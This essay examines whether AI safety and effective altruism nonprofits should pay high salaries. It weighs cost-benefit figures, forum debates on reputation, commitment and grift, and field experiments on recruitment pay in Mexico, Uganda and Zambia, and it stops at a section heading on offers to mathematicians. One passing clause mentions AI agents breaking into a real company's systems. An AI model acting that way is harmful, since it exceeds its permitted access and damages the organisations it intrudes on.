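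Leaders in the 2017 survey expected bitterness among long-serving staff, a worse culture and resignations. The cost of these effects is hard to estimate, but the cost of a resignation can be worked out roughly from the 2024 figures. If the preferred candidate is worth $455,278 more than the runner-up and costs $350,000 more, the employer gains about $105,000. Losing a junior colleague and leaving the job empty would cost $272,222, so a 40 per cent chance of one such resignation would cancel the gain. The cost would be lower if the employer could replace the colleague quickly, and higher if several people left.

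Keeping the salary secret would avoid some of this, but probably only until the nonprofit's tax return came out. Salaries are also hard to cut once people are used to them, so an employer unsure how much to offer has some reason to start low, though an offer that is too low may lose the candidate.

### Who would come for the money

In the post *Considerations on Compensation*, a software engineer who donates to MIRI tries to work out where the extra workers would come from. Some would be people who "earn to give" (take a well-paid job in order to donate). They may agree with a nonprofit's aims but have a mortgage or children in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a typical nonprofit salary doesn't go far. They may also want savings in case they change their minds. Software engineers also risk falling behind in their careers, since most nonprofit jobs do less for a CV than a job at a large technology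 company, and the lost future earnings could exceed the pay cut. The engineer doesn't expect money to persuade people who already know the arguments and reject them.

High salaries may do more to attract people who have never heard of the work. Engineers discuss online which companies pay best, and if a nonprofit matched the technology giants, some would be surprised enough to look up what it does. A high salary would also signal status. People who want to do important work often judge a job's importance partly by its salary, and some in AI safety argue that ambitious researchers won't take the field seriously until it offers the salaries and perks they associate with success.

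People inside the movement do not always take a high salary as a sign that funders value the job. Commenters on *Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why* disagreed about this, and one pointed out that high pay could also be a sign of bad management or trouble with hiring. He said that when he sees a very high salary, he sometimes assumes the employer will find someone anyway, and he would rather work at a poorer organisation where he might make more difference. A raise could therefore attract outsiders but put off some people who already support the cause. The outsiders are probably the larger group, but that is a guess.

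### Are these jobs overpaid already?

The post itself argues that pay is too high. EA organisations turn away many talented applicants, and many people would accept less than the market rate for the meaningful work and like-minded colleagues these jobs offer. Yet organisations with plenty of money bid against each other for the same candidates, basing their offers on how much good each person could do. This transfers money from donors to staff, and new organisations with small budgets can't compete. One of the few figures in the discussion is the advertised salary for an office manager at an EA centre in New York, which was $85,000 to $100,000 when the local average was about $55,000.

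Other commenters thought this comparison was misleading. They said that an office manager at Google earned about $85,000, and that setting up a new office without a large local team is harder than running an established one. They also said that EA groups had been short of good operations staff for more than five years, and that many people doing this work could have been consultants or programmers.

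Critics and defenders of high pay may be right about different jobs. Around the end of the 2010s, 80,000 Hours estimated that applicants to EA organisations had a less than 10 per cent chance of success, sometimes much less, with 20 to 40 openings a year. An employer with dozens of acceptable candidates for a general research job gains little by attracting more. But even a large pool of applicants may include nobody who can run a research team or secure a computer network, and a higher salary is then worth trying for that job alone. A donor can't judge whether a salary is too high by counting applicants. It would be more useful to know how much worse the best candidate would have been at a lower salary.

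The complaint about bidding is stronger from the viewpoint of the donors who provide most of the funding. If METR and Redwood both wanted the same researcher and Coefficient was covering her salary at either, the competition would raise her salary without adding a researcher. The post recommended that grantmakers agree on a salary formula or, failing that, that employers do so. A lawyer who had worked on competition issues replied that an agreement between employers would very likely be illegal in the US, and that the law applies to nonprofits too. A funder that independently caps salaries as a condition of its grants may run less legal risk, but it might also lose some of the people it most wants to attract.

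### Offers to researchers at the labs

In 2026 a contributor to the forum proposed using the new philanthropic money from AI fortunes to hire senior researchers away from frontier labs. The labs had drawn leading scientists out of universities by offering up to five times their salaries, and donors could now do the same to the labs. The contributor accepted that nobody could match packages of $250 million, but estimated that most senior researchers earned $500,000 to $1 million and suggested offering them about that much, plus computing power for their work.

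Twenty researchers at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, roughly 2 per cent of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026. None would earn enough to trigger the excise tax. Raising existing researchers' pay to match could cost much more. If the field already had 100 researchers on $394,000, the midpoint of METR's range, raising them all to $1 million would add about $61 million a year, bringing the total cost per recruit to about $4 million a year.

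In 2018 the median respondent thought Open Philanthropy should pay $2.5 million to add a technical safety researcher to the community for good. That would cover two and a half years at $1 million a year. Donors have much more money now and should probably be willing to pay more. The gain also depends on what the recruit was doing before. Someone who leaves a lab's safety team is already working on the problem, so the donor is paying only for whatever she can do better outside the lab. A researcher who had been making models more capable would be an addition to safety work, though the lab would presumably try to replace her.

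The lab could also raise its own offer. OpenAI's reported average share award of $1.5 million is already more than the whole package in the proposal, and OpenAI also pays salaries. The proposed offers would therefore appeal mostly to people who already had doubts about working at a lab, and some of them might accept $500,000.

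## How could high pay damage a donor-funded field?

The calculations so far leave out how other people react to a salary. If it drives away a donor or a good recruit, the field could lose far more than the $350,000 a year that separates the two candidates. Rosenfeld's April 2022 post and the replies to it describe several ways this could happen.

### Criticism from outside

Rosenfeld found himself defending the movement's spending more often than he answered the standard objections to effective altruism, such as whether anyone can compare charities. Outsiders who heard that the movement had more money than it could spend well saw an apparent contradiction, because people were still dying of malaria. Rosenfeld feared that people who had joined because of global poverty would leave over this.

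Julia Wise replied that donations to the charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates charities, were also growing fast. The year before, GiveWell had more money than its charities could use while meeting its usual standard of doing eight times as much good as giving cash to poor people. Another commenter expected money to run short again as GiveWell found more to fund. The contradiction was therefore weaker in 2022 than it looked, but few newspaper readers would have known that.

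AI safety may be more exposed to this criticism than work on poverty. Schubert suggested in a forum comment that some people see the far future as a "luxury problem" and think that worrying about it reveals privilege. He thought this attitude might be especially common towards AI risk. It has probably weakened now that AI agents have broken into a real company's systems, but a high salary would still make the charge of privilege easier to believe.

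A forum post called *EA's Image Problem* attributes the anger to a mismatch between moral claims and comfortable lives. Outsiders who think effective altruists consider themselves better than other people will resent learning how little some of them sacrifice. A nonprofit that describes its staff as skilled professionals doing important research, and makes no claim about their virtue, should attract less of this resentment.

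### Newcomers who walk away

Some of the complaints Rosenfeld heard came from committed members, and one came from a sympathetic student who might otherwise have been more involved. A commenter described a party where the organisers had spent hundreds of pounds too much on food, most of which went to waste. The commenter would have been much less likely to stay if this had happened early on. Someone else had heard a guest at a similar event remark that such habits alienate young people from less privileged backgrounds.

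Others had the opposite reaction. One commenter had been bothered, as a newcomer, by the community's reluctance to spend money on retreats, dinners and pay even when the benefits seemed clearly larger than the costs. To this commenter, people seemed to be acting the way they thought altruists should, without working out what would do the most good. Ben West, who had hiring experience, said many more candidates asked why, if the work was so important, the salary wasn't far above the market rate than asked why it was so high.

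West's experience probably understates the objections to high pay, because candidates have an interest in asking for more and anyone repelled by the salary may never have applied. But members of the movement may overstate the objections. Ryan Carey pointed out that a frugal movement attracts frugal people, so more people outside it probably dislike frugality than its members would guess.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, explained that frugality had mattered so much because it was a hard-to-fake signal of altruism. Only someone who cared would live cheaply and give the rest away. He thought the signal no longer worked but didn't entirely regret this, since frugality had also put off people who wanted a normal middle-class family life and went to large technology companies instead. He suggested other signals, such as attempting ambitious projects that might fail, or giving away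 at least 10 per cent of one's income.

Zachary Brown was less willing to give up frugality. He argued that when a community claims to be altruistic, outsiders can reasonably ask for evidence that self-interest wouldn't explain equally well, which in practice means visible personal sacrifice. The $500,000 researcher could give away 10 per cent and still have $450,000 before tax. Her bigger sacrifice is the lab salary she turned down, which outsiders won't know about unless somebody tells them.

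For experienced engineers, West's account seems more relevant than stories about wasted food, because they are comparing job offers. But students and volunteers, who may never apply for the $500,000 job, could easily hear about it and decide that the movement isn't for them.

### One careless funder

Rosenfeld also worried that a single misstep could attract headlines and stick in people's minds, even if most funders were careful. He connected this to the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several people can each take the same action alone and each might misjudge its effects. Even if most of them see that the action is harmful, it will still happen if the most optimistic one goes ahead.

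The risk that at least one funder will approve a salary that harms the field grows with the number of funders, even if each is as careful as before. Suppose, for illustration, that each funder has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving such a salary and that they decide independently. With three funders, the chance that at least one approves it is 14 per cent. With ten, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. AI safety's heavy dependence on Coefficient has limited the number of independent decisions, but other large donors are now arriving.

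The curse explains why somebody is likely to make the mistake, but the damage spreads because outsiders often don't distinguish between organisations in the same movement. A nonprofit that pays modestly could lose a donor because of a salary at another nonprofit, even though it had no power to block that salary.

Schubert agrees that having many separate grantmakers makes harmful projects more likely to get money, but adds that how much the grantmakers talk to each other also matters. Rosenfeld proposed a central forum where funders could agree on policies while considering how they would look to the public. Agreeing on salaries carries antitrust risk, so funders would be safer using the forum to warn each other about likely news stories.

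### Money and judgement

Rosenfeld also worried that money distorts the judgement of those who receive it, which could happen even if nobody outside the field noticed the money. He imagined a first-year student who reads a free book about effective altruism and then learns that organisations will pay her to run a student group and fly her to conferences. She has little reason to look hard for flaws in the ideas. He had met several organisers who weren't convinced that the far future should be the priority but followed the money anyway, and he thought people who benefited from the funding would find it harder to publish criticism. A researcher on $500,000 who began to suspect that her project was useless would be under stronger pressure to dismiss the thought. Feedback is weak in work on long-term risks, so it could take years for anyone else to notice the problem.

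### A demand for evidence, and one small survey

One commenter liked the post but thought it had too little evidence. The claim that "many" effective altruists felt uncomfortable seemed to come from two blog posts and their mixed comments, and much of the other evidence was what Rosenfeld had heard in conversation. The commenter wanted a careful survey of insiders, newcomers, allies and the general public.

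The same commenter argued that worrying about optics on such thin evidence could itself cause harm. If people keep repeating a few casual remarks, the remarks start to look like a consensus. Hostile critics get a list of weak points to attack. New members, who mostly haven't yet achieved much, may feel guilty about accepting a free meal or applying for a job.

An organiser from Harvard's EA group replied with survey data. After an all-expenses-paid retreat that spring, the group had used an anonymous form to ask how uncomfortable the spending had made people feel, on a scale from 1 to 10. All 18 respondents answered the question. The mean was 3.1, the median was 3 and the most common answer was 1.

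One person answered 9, but otherwise praised the retreat and suggested adding daily Covid tests, which would have cost more. The organiser thought it more likely than not that this person had read the scale backwards. If so, the answer should have been 2, which would lower the mean to about 2.7. Nobody mentioned money when asked for their overall opinion, and nobody suggested spending less next time. When asked whether the retreat had made them want to be part of the community more or less, the average answer was 8.3.

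The organiser admitted that the sample was biased, since everyone in it had accepted a free retreat and anyone who found the idea distasteful had probably stayed at home. If a third of the students invited had refused for that reason, the results would have looked the same. The sample was also small. Even if 10 per cent of people like the attendees minded enough to complain, there would be about a one in seven chance of hearing no complaints from a group of 18. The survey is decent evidence that the spending didn't upset most of those who came, but it can't show how many people the spending kept away. Reactions to a weekend retreat are also a poor guide to how people feel about a $500,000 salary.

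Schubert, the main advocate of higher pay, called Rosenfeld's post the best of the recent ones on the subject. He also wrote a separate post on reputation, *An analysis of reputational arguments for sacrificial behaviour in effective altruism*. In *Remuneration in effective altruism*, the summary of his series, he is fairly critical of using low pay to test people's commitment but "a bit more ambivalent" about reputational arguments. Elsewhere he doubted that a movement should demand sacrifices because they are good signals. He preferred demands that do good directly, such as expecting people to admit when they are wrong.

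### How donors react

Research on charitable giving offers better evidence than forum comments, though most of it concerns ordinary donors. *Avoiding Overhead Aversion in Charity* (Gneezy, Keenan and Gneezy, 2014) tested people's reluctance to give to charities that spend much on salaries and administration. An education charity wrote to 40,000 Americans who had given to similar causes, sending each of four letters to 10,000 people. One letter only asked for money, while the other three described different uses of a $10,000 gift from a private donor.

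| What the letter said about the $10,000 | Share who donated | Total raised |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of a gift | 3.4% | $8,040 |
| It had started off the campaign | 4.8% | $13,220 |
| It would match other people's donations | 4.4% | $12,210 |
| It had paid all the overhead costs | 8.6% | $23,120 |

The overhead letter raised nearly three times as much as the plain one. The charity had overhead costs in every version, so these donors seem to have minded paying for overhead themselves more than they minded its existence. A safety nonprofit could similarly ask a large funder to cover the highest salaries and small donors to pay for something else. That might look like a trick, since money saved in one part of a budget can be spent on another.

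The experiment applies more to executives and administrators than to researchers, because research nonprofits normally record a scientist's salary as programme spending, not overhead. Donors may not care about that distinction when the salary is $500,000, but the experiment didn't test how donors react to one person's pay.

Balsam and Harris (2014), in *The Impact of CEO Compensation on Nonprofit Donations*, found that donations fell after the media reported that a nonprofit's chief executive was highly paid, which is closer to what Rosenfeld feared. This evidence comes from real charities, but reporters don't choose which charities to cover at random. A charity that gets bad press about pay may have other problems that would have reduced its donations anyway.

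*Dimensions of Altruism* reports five psychology studies that may explain this reaction. Participants judged people who did good mainly by how much they had personally sacrificed, and much less by how much they had helped. The participants treated sacrifice as a sign of good character. They gave more attention to results when the gift was time instead of money, and when they compared an ineffective act that took a large sacrifice side by side with an effective act that took a small one.

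This suggests that how a nonprofit presents a salary could affect how people judge it. Readers who see only "$500,000" may see no sacrifice. They might be more forgiving if the article also mentioned the $1 million the researcher could earn at a lab and the safety flaws she had found. But participants in those studies weren't judging paid researchers, and people who gain personally from doing good tend to get less credit for it.

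Rosenfeld recommended that student groups publish rough cost-benefit analyses of their spending, but that could backfire with the public. *Does Maximizing Good Make People Look Bad?* describes seven studies in which people who deliberated about the cost-effectiveness of charities came across as less moral and less desirable company than people who empathised with those in need. The participants were judging donors, not employers, but a public calculation that one researcher is worth $500,000 might seem similarly cold, though a grantmaker would probably want to see it.

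### Many small donors or a few large ones

A large funder is unlikely to withdraw because of a salary it has already approved in a budget. Coefficient even encourages grantees to consider paying more. So the finding that small donors dislike overhead probably doesn't apply to the funders who provide most of the money. The field won't lose much money if some small donors do react. If they provided 2 per cent of a nonprofit's $10 million budget (an invented figure) and half of them left, it would lose about $100,000.

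But relying on a few donors makes the worst case much worse. A charity whose 10,000 donors each become 5 per cent less likely to give will lose about 5 per cent of its income. A field whose one dominant donor becomes 5 per cent less likely to give will probably lose nothing, but it has a one in twenty chance of losing most of its income. Average results from thousands of donors are little help in predicting what one wealthy couple will do.

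Large donors can also leave for reasons other than their grantees' pay. Rosenfeld named three people who had recently pledged billions: Moskovitz, Tuna and Sam Bankman-Fried. Seven months later Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in a fraud, and his money was gone. A large donor could also withdraw because of political pressure or embarrassment, and a story about salaries might contribute to either.

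### Adding reputation to the cost of a hire

A reputational cost can go into the same calculation as the salary. Let *V* be the value of a hire after subtracting her pay, *L* the loss if a scandal over pay breaks out, and *d* the amount by which hiring her raises the chance of that scandal. The expected reputational cost is *d* × *L*, so the hire is worth making only if

*d* < *V*/*L*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hire is worth $1.6 million net and a scandal would cost the field $50 million in donations. The hire is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a scandal by less than 3.2 percentage points, which is $1.6 million divided by $50 million. If the chance rises from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, the expected cost of the added risk is $1 million and hiring her is still worthwhile. If it rises from 1 per cent to 6 per cent, the expected cost is $2.5 million and the employer should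 choose someone else.

This compares hiring her with hiring nobody, but there is usually a runner-up. In the 2024 survey of EA organisations, the typical preferred candidate for a senior job was worth about $105,000 more than the runner-up after subtracting the extra $350,000 in pay, if the answers were for a single year. A much smaller risk would therefore change the decision. The table shows the largest acceptable rise in the chance of a scandal, in percentage points. The amount in the last column is close to what Coefficient gave in 2025, so it represents losing the main funder for a year.

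| Net gain from the hire | Scandal costs $5 million | Scandal costs $50 million | Scandal costs $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $105,000 (over the runner-up) | 2.1 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| $1.6 million (over nobody) | 32 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

An employer and a funder can reach different conclusions from the same facts. Suppose that $10 million of the $50 million loss would fall on the employer and $40 million on other nonprofits. An employer that counts only its own losses will accept a rise of up to 16 percentage points in the chance of that loss, while a funder that cares about the whole field should stop at 3.2. A funder therefore has good reason to review very high salaries itself instead of leaving them entirely to the employer.

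The loss also depends on where the donations go instead. If a scandal takes $50 million from one nonprofit and donors give half of it to other good safety groups, the field loses only $25 million and the limit doubles to 6.4 points. Even without a scandal, high pay might slowly use up goodwill that would have brought in allies and volunteers. The formula leaves out this loss unless someone adds it as a separate term.

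Nobody knows the real value of *d*. Scandals over pay are rare, and whether a salary causes one depends on things like who is looking for a story that month. Suppose high pay raised an employer's yearly chance of a scandal from 2 per cent to 5.2 per cent, the break-even rise in the example. To detect that reliably, a researcher would need to observe roughly 500 employers with high pay and 500 with low pay for a year, far more than AI safety has.

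*L* is just as uncertain. It depends mostly on how a few rich people would react to a story that hasn't been written. Donors who leave don't always explain why, and there is no record of the recruits who stay away. The effect could even be positive for some audiences, if West's candidates are typical and high pay makes the work look more serious.

Each new high salary should also be judged by how much risk it adds, not by the total risk from high pay. Critics of large nonprofit salaries can already cite the $599,970 that MIRI paid Yudkowsky in 2024, so paying another researcher $500,000 may add very little risk, while the first researcher paid $2 million would give reporters a new story.

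## Does higher pay attract abler people or less committed ones?

A high salary changes who applies for a job, even if the press never reports it. Donors hope the extra applicants will be more capable. Ozden warned in a 2022 post that they would be less committed, and that the organisation would drift from its purpose.

### How an organisation could drift

Ozden thinks strongly altruistic people are content with moderate pay, so a high salary mostly adds applicants who are less altruistic. In a small organisation, even a new operations manager soon helps choose other staff. People tend to hire others like themselves, so a less committed manager is likely to help hire less committed staff. Such staff could eventually become the majority without anyone planning it.

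His evidence comes mostly from personal experience. In a group he belonged to, two less committed members disrupted the work of ten people and nearly drove out some of the best performers. He doesn't say that pay had attracted those two, so the story supports his claim about influence but not his claim about salaries.

Committed staff need not disappear, even if less committed staff hire fewer committed people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that committed staff hire a committed person 90 per cent of the time and other staff do so 50 per cent of the time. After many rounds of hiring, the committed share *c* settles where *c* = 0.9*c* + 0.5(1 − *c*), which is about 83 per cent. If higher pay lowers both rates by 10 points, the share settles at about 67 per cent. This fall of nearly 17 points is serious, but most staff are still committed. It exceeds 10 points because the less committed recruits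 go on to hire fewer committed people themselves.

Ozden had no objection to salaries of $80,000, but worried about organisations regularly paying $150,000 or more, or over 120 per cent of the market rate. He considered a rule of paying people 80 per cent of what they could earn elsewhere, and a smaller share at higher salaries, such as $120,000 for someone who could earn $200,000. He thought $400,000 somewhat excessive even for someone who could earn $500,000 at a company.

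He also allowed an exception that is important for AI safety. Someone who expects dangerous AI soon might reasonably accept less commitment in return for more ability. An organization that hires less committed people takes years to drift from its mission, so drift is a smaller worry for a project that has to succeed within two or three.

### Low pay as a test of commitment

Ozden doubted that interviewers could tell a candidate who scores 7 out of 10 for altruism from one who scores 8. An employer who can't see commitment directly could offer modest pay and see who accepts. Accepting would be a "costly signal", much like the frugality Todd described. A committed researcher wants the work to succeed, which gives her some compensation for the lost income that someone who only wants a good job wouldn't have.

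A commenter on Ozden's post thought that willingness to accept a lower salary would become a more useful test of commitment as effective altruism grew. As people publish more about the movement's ideas, candidates can more easily learn what to say, but accepting less pay is harder to fake.

Schubert replied that the test would err in both directions. Some highly committed people won't work for low pay, and other commenters gave examples of people supporting children, ageing parents, or a spouse who couldn't work because of a disability or a visa. But many people from the wider nonprofit world would accept a low salary without caring much about effective altruism's principles. Ozden found this second group hard to imagine, because they could work on climate change for similar money instead of choosing a field as odd as AI safety. Schubert answered that a fair number of applicants like the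 movement but understand it only shallowly, and that modest pay doesn't deter them because their alternatives are jobs at other charities.

He supported this with research on the general population led by the psychologist Lucius Caviola, in which he had taken part. The researchers measured "expansive altruism", a willingness to give resources to others, including distant strangers, and "effectiveness-focus", a willingness to choose the most effective ways of helping. The correlation between the two was only about 0.24. If both traits follow a bell curve, a person with above-average generosity has about a 58 per cent chance of being above average in effectiveness-focus, compared with 50 per cent for someone picked at random. So even if low pay selects for generosity, it would do little to select people who will choose the most important research questions.

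Another commenter thought the result showed much less than Schubert claimed. A correlation of 0.24 is fairly large for personality research. The researchers had also chosen their questionnaire items partly for how well they predicted interest in effective altruism. That is a good way to build a predictor, but it can raise or lower the correlation between the underlying traits, and nobody can tell which from the data. A similar measure of impartial generosity correlated at 0.39 with effectiveness-focus, which would raise the 58 per cent to about 63 per cent.

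The bigger gap is between the general population and people who apply to an AI safety nonprofit. Applicants have already shown an unusual interest, and the two traits could be more or less closely correlated among them. Schubert conceded that applicants might differ. Neither scale measured willingness to accept lower pay, which Ozden conceded he had been treating as if it were commitment.

Schubert wanted recruiters to look directly for the traits they need, such as openness to changing causes and resistance to wishful reasoning, though he admitted that this is hard. A recruiter could also use low pay as a test of commitment, but there is little evidence that the test works, and it can drive away the best candidate.

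### Grift

Ben Kuhn worried in 2022 that plentiful money would attract grifters, who don't share the movement's aims at all and see it as a source of easy money. He argued that this was a larger risk than how the money looked or how it clouded the judgement of well-meaning people.

Kuhn expected grifters to take a growing share of the money, and thought that without countermeasures an organisation would end up close to 100 per cent grift. A loss that stayed at half might seem tolerable, since it would only halve the movement's effectiveness, and the best projects may be many times better than the average one. Drawing on the book *Moral Mazes* and on conversations about large companies, he described managers who put their own advancement first and so get promoted ahead of those who put the organisation first. These managers push out honest colleagues, whose behaviour they find hard to predict,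 and control what their superiors hear. A friend told him that senior staff at one company signed a memo warning that a certain manager's promotion would be a disaster, and the manager got the promotion in the next round anyway.

One commenter thought the damage would come well before that. Grifters benefit when nobody can tell who is doing real work, so they have a reason to create confusion. If half a community were grifters, it would achieve almost nothing, because even the honest half would have a badly distorted picture of the world. Kuhn accepted that his title had obscured this point, and he changed it.

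His evidence that this was already happening was slight. He had heard second-hand of people saying that a few of the right words would get you free things. He had also met someone with substantial funding who admitted that the case for it was tenuous by the donors' own standards. Sceptics replied that funders turn many people down and eventually want results. When asked to name an AI safety organisation that had lost funding over poor results, one commenter did so and said others weren't public. Another thought that grifters often start out honest. Their projects fail, they find they can still look successful by distorting the truth a little, and they carry on, so no test at the hiring stage would catch them.

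Kuhn was writing about money in general, and his argument seems stronger for grants to people with no manager than for salaried research jobs. A capable opportunist who could get $1 million from a frontier lab has little reason to take $500,000 at a nonprofit, but an incapable one still has strong reason to apply.

### What happened when employers advertised more

So far, both sides have offered plausible explanations. Economists have run field experiments on the same question, though with public service jobs in poorer countries.

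In 2011 the Mexican government was hiring 350 community development agents to work in poor and often violent municipalities. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, describe how the government randomly assigned each locality one of two advertised salaries. The salary was 5,000 pesos a month (about $500 at the time) in 65 localities and 3,750 pesos in another 41. Applicants learned the figure when they registered, then decided whether to take a three-hour exam covering reasoning, personality and motivation for public service.

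*The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, from J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials of anti-poverty policies, reports that the higher salary brought in 26 per cent more applicants, who were better on average. Applicants at the better-paid sites had earned 22 per cent more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on motivation for public service. That difference is small, enough to move a typical applicant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, but it is the opposite of what Ozden predicted. Applicants filled in the questionnaire while trying to get the job, so some probably exaggerated their public spirit, though that was equally tempting at both salaries.

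Higher pay also raised the share of selected candidates who accepted the job, from 43 to 58 per cent. Combined with the extra applications, this implies a labour supply elasticity of about 2.15. At that elasticity, hiring one more worker costs roughly one and a half times the salary, compared with 11 times at the elasticity of 0.1 that the forum's pessimist guessed. But the Mexican estimate is for a single employer, and the elasticity for a whole field would be lower. The study also didn't track how well the recruits worked.

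*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found something closer to what Ozden feared. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting women in rural Uganda as part-time health promoters, who visit households, check on pregnant women and sell soap and medicines for a small profit. Their earnings varied widely. Women in some villages read a leaflet promising up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), while others read that they would earn up to 30,000 shillings, or at least 7,000.

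*Financial Incentives as Signals* reports that in the recruitment experiment, which covered 4,863 women in 315 microfinance groups, higher advertised earnings attracted 36 per cent more applicants but made women who had previously volunteered in health less likely to apply. A separate experiment, described in J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, helps to explain why. In its comparison group, 40 per cent thought the job put private gain ahead of helping the community, and advertising the highest earnings raised that share by about 7 percentage points. The women had little other information, so they took the earnings as a clue to what sort of job it was.

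The recruits who had expected to earn the least also performed better and carried out more checks before and after births. After two years, those who had read the highest earnings figure were about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit. BRAC responded by playing down the earnings and presenting the role as volunteering.

Some of those resignations may have had little to do with commitment. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, attribute the extra resignations in Uganda to women who earned less than they had expected. A devoted health promoter might quit for that reason too. An AI safety nonprofit that pays the salary it advertises wouldn't have this problem.

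Ashraf and colleagues ran an experiment in Zambia in 2010, when the government was creating a new post for rural health workers, and varied the advertised career prospects instead of pay. In half of the 48 districts, posters invited people to "boost your career" and listed better jobs they could move up to, such as nurse. In the other half, posters invited them to serve their community. Neither poster gave a salary, but the career message was still partly about money, because a nurse started on $530 a month and the new health workers on $290.

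The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results and more ambition. They scored lower on average for commitment to the community, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Among the top-ranked candidates in each place there was no gap, though these estimates are imprecise. The measure may have been unfair to ambitious people, since half of it depended on whether they expected to stay in the community for the next five to ten years.

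The results on the job are more convincing because everyone trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so later differences should reflect who had applied rather than what they hoped to gain. Recruits from the career districts made 29 per cent more household visits than the other recruits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight was 25 per cent lower. They were no more likely to leave, and by 2019 only five of the 307 health workers from both groups had applied for the training required for a higher post.

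### Why the experiments disagree

| | Mexico | Uganda | Zambia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the advertisements varied | Salary | Expected earnings | Career prospects |
| Applicants per job | About 6 | 2 to 3 | About 7 |
| How the employer chose | At random among those who passed a reasoning test | One officer picked from each group | Panels favoured high exam scores |
| Commitment of applicants | Slightly higher | Lower | Possibly lower, but not at the top |
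| Performance in the job | Not studied | Worse | Better |

The employers chose their staff in very different ways. In Zambia, panels picked two people from nine or ten interviewees and gave a lot of weight to skill. They therefore hired from the top of the pool, where ability and commitment went together. In Uganda, the officer often had only two or three women to choose from, so a change in who applied was likely to change who got the job. Ozden's argument compares the median applicant at two salaries. That describes the pool reasonably well, but not the people hired by an employer that rejects more than 90 per cent of applicants, as 80,000 Hours estimated EA organisations did around 2020.

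Ability and commitment go together at the top for a simple reason. In the model that Dal Bó and colleagues use, a person takes the job if

*w* + *p* ≥ *v*,

where *w* is the salary, *v* is what she could earn elsewhere, and *p* is the value she puts on doing this particular work. Very able people have a high *v*, so those who still apply must have a high *p*. Less able people may apply simply because it is the best-paid job they can get.

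In the model, a raise can also move average commitment either way. If *p* and *v* are unrelated in the population, a higher salary lowers the average *p* of applicants, because people no longer need to care as much to find the job worthwhile. If the people who care most also tend to have much better outside options, a raise can increase the average by bringing in committed people whom the low salary kept out. Dal Bó and colleagues think something like this happened in Mexico. Nobody knows which case fits AI safety, but the second is plausible because effective altruism has recruited heavily among people with good career prospects.

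The Ugandan women also knew less about the job than most candidates for a research post at METR would. J-PAL limits its conclusion about motivation to cases where people have incomplete information. Experienced researchers can read an organisation's papers and talk to its staff, so a high salary should have little effect on what they believe about its purpose. A student who has only just heard of the field might well draw the same conclusion as the women in Uganda did.

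### Specialists who could work at a lab

The condition *w* + *p* ≥ *v* helps in judging a $500,000 salary because it shows that commitment depends on the gap between the salary and the alternative. The table shows the smallest amount a candidate must be giving up to do the work.

| Salary offered | Could earn $200,000 elsewhere | Could earn $500,000 elsewhere | Could earn $1 million elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
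| $150,000 | $50,000 | $350,000 | $850,000 |
| $500,000 | Nothing | Nothing | $500,000 |
| $900,000 | Nothing | Nothing | $100,000 |

A researcher who turns down $1 million for $500,000 gives up ten times as much as someone who turns down $200,000 for $150,000. By Ozden's own reasoning, she has given the stronger signal of commitment, though some of her reasons may be selfish, such as pleasant colleagues or relief at not working for a lab. One commenter on his post said that, for many people, work that fits their values is worth a large pay cut on purely selfish grounds.

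The middle column shows the danger. Anyone who could earn $500,000 or less elsewhere makes no financial sacrifice by taking a $500,000 salary, and there are far more such people than there are researchers with million-dollar offers. The employer then has to recognise the best candidates among them. If it can, higher pay should bring in people who are both able and committed, much as in Zambia. Otherwise, it will hire many people who came for the money and aren't especially good either. Exam results helped the panels in Zambia, but research ability is harder to judge, especially in a young field with weak feedback. The reply to Kuhn about grifters making real work hard to recognise is worrying because high pay is safe only if employers can tell which researchers are good.

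An offer from a frontier lab is a partial check on a candidate, since the lab has already assessed her technical ability, but it doesn't show whether she would choose good safety projects. An employer could also raise the salary only for people whose earlier work it can inspect, though this would leave out some promising newcomers.

The experiments can't establish how specialists would behave. The one in Mexico raised pay by a third, whereas going from $150,000 to $500,000 more than triples it. Applicants in Mexico had last earned an average of 4,276 pesos a month, so the higher salary was a raise for many of them, while the safety researcher would be taking a pay cut. In Zambia, just over half of those qualified to apply had no paid work. A supervisor can also count household visits, which would make it harder for an uncommitted health worker to stray from the work than for an uncommitted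 researcher.

Álvarez-Parra, Brassiolo and Fajardo (2021), in *Who attract the public sector compensation schemes?*, come a little closer to the case of high earners. In experiments within a household survey in ten Latin American cities, they found that public jobs appealed less to able people because pay was flat, performance was rarely rewarded, and top salaries were lower than in the private sector. This supports the view that low pay keeps out some of the best candidates. But the survey measured how attractive people found the jobs, not whether they took them, and top salaries in those cities are far below those at a frontier lab.

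If the gap between nonprofit pay and outside pay is what matters, donors should worry less about the commitment of star researchers than about the commitment of junior and operations staff, whose nonprofit salary may be the best they can get. In 2022 Ozden noted that 80,000 Hours was offering £58,400 for an operations specialist with a year's experience, while a friend of his had spent two or three years managing projects at a City law firm for £40,000 to £50,000. Someone who had read many people's career plans replied that job titles are misleading and that most of these staff could earn at least as much elsewhere. Ozden accepted this for many of them, but knew a fair number of people early in their careers in Britain who couldn't.

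Even so, some people who come for the money may grow to care about the work. Another commenter knew at least two people who had joined an introductory course on effective altruism because the jobs paid well. The commenter expected some people like them to fake their interest and others to become sincere. No test at the time of hiring could predict who would become sincere.

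## Should donors offer millions to the world's best mathematicians?

Some people in AI safety have suggested that donors go far beyond $500,000 and offer millions of dollars to a few of the most gifted people alive, most of whom have never worked on AI. Their usual example is Terence Tao, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who in 2006 won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. Donors would pay Tao to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably pursue the aims people intend.

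### From a comment to a $5 million offer

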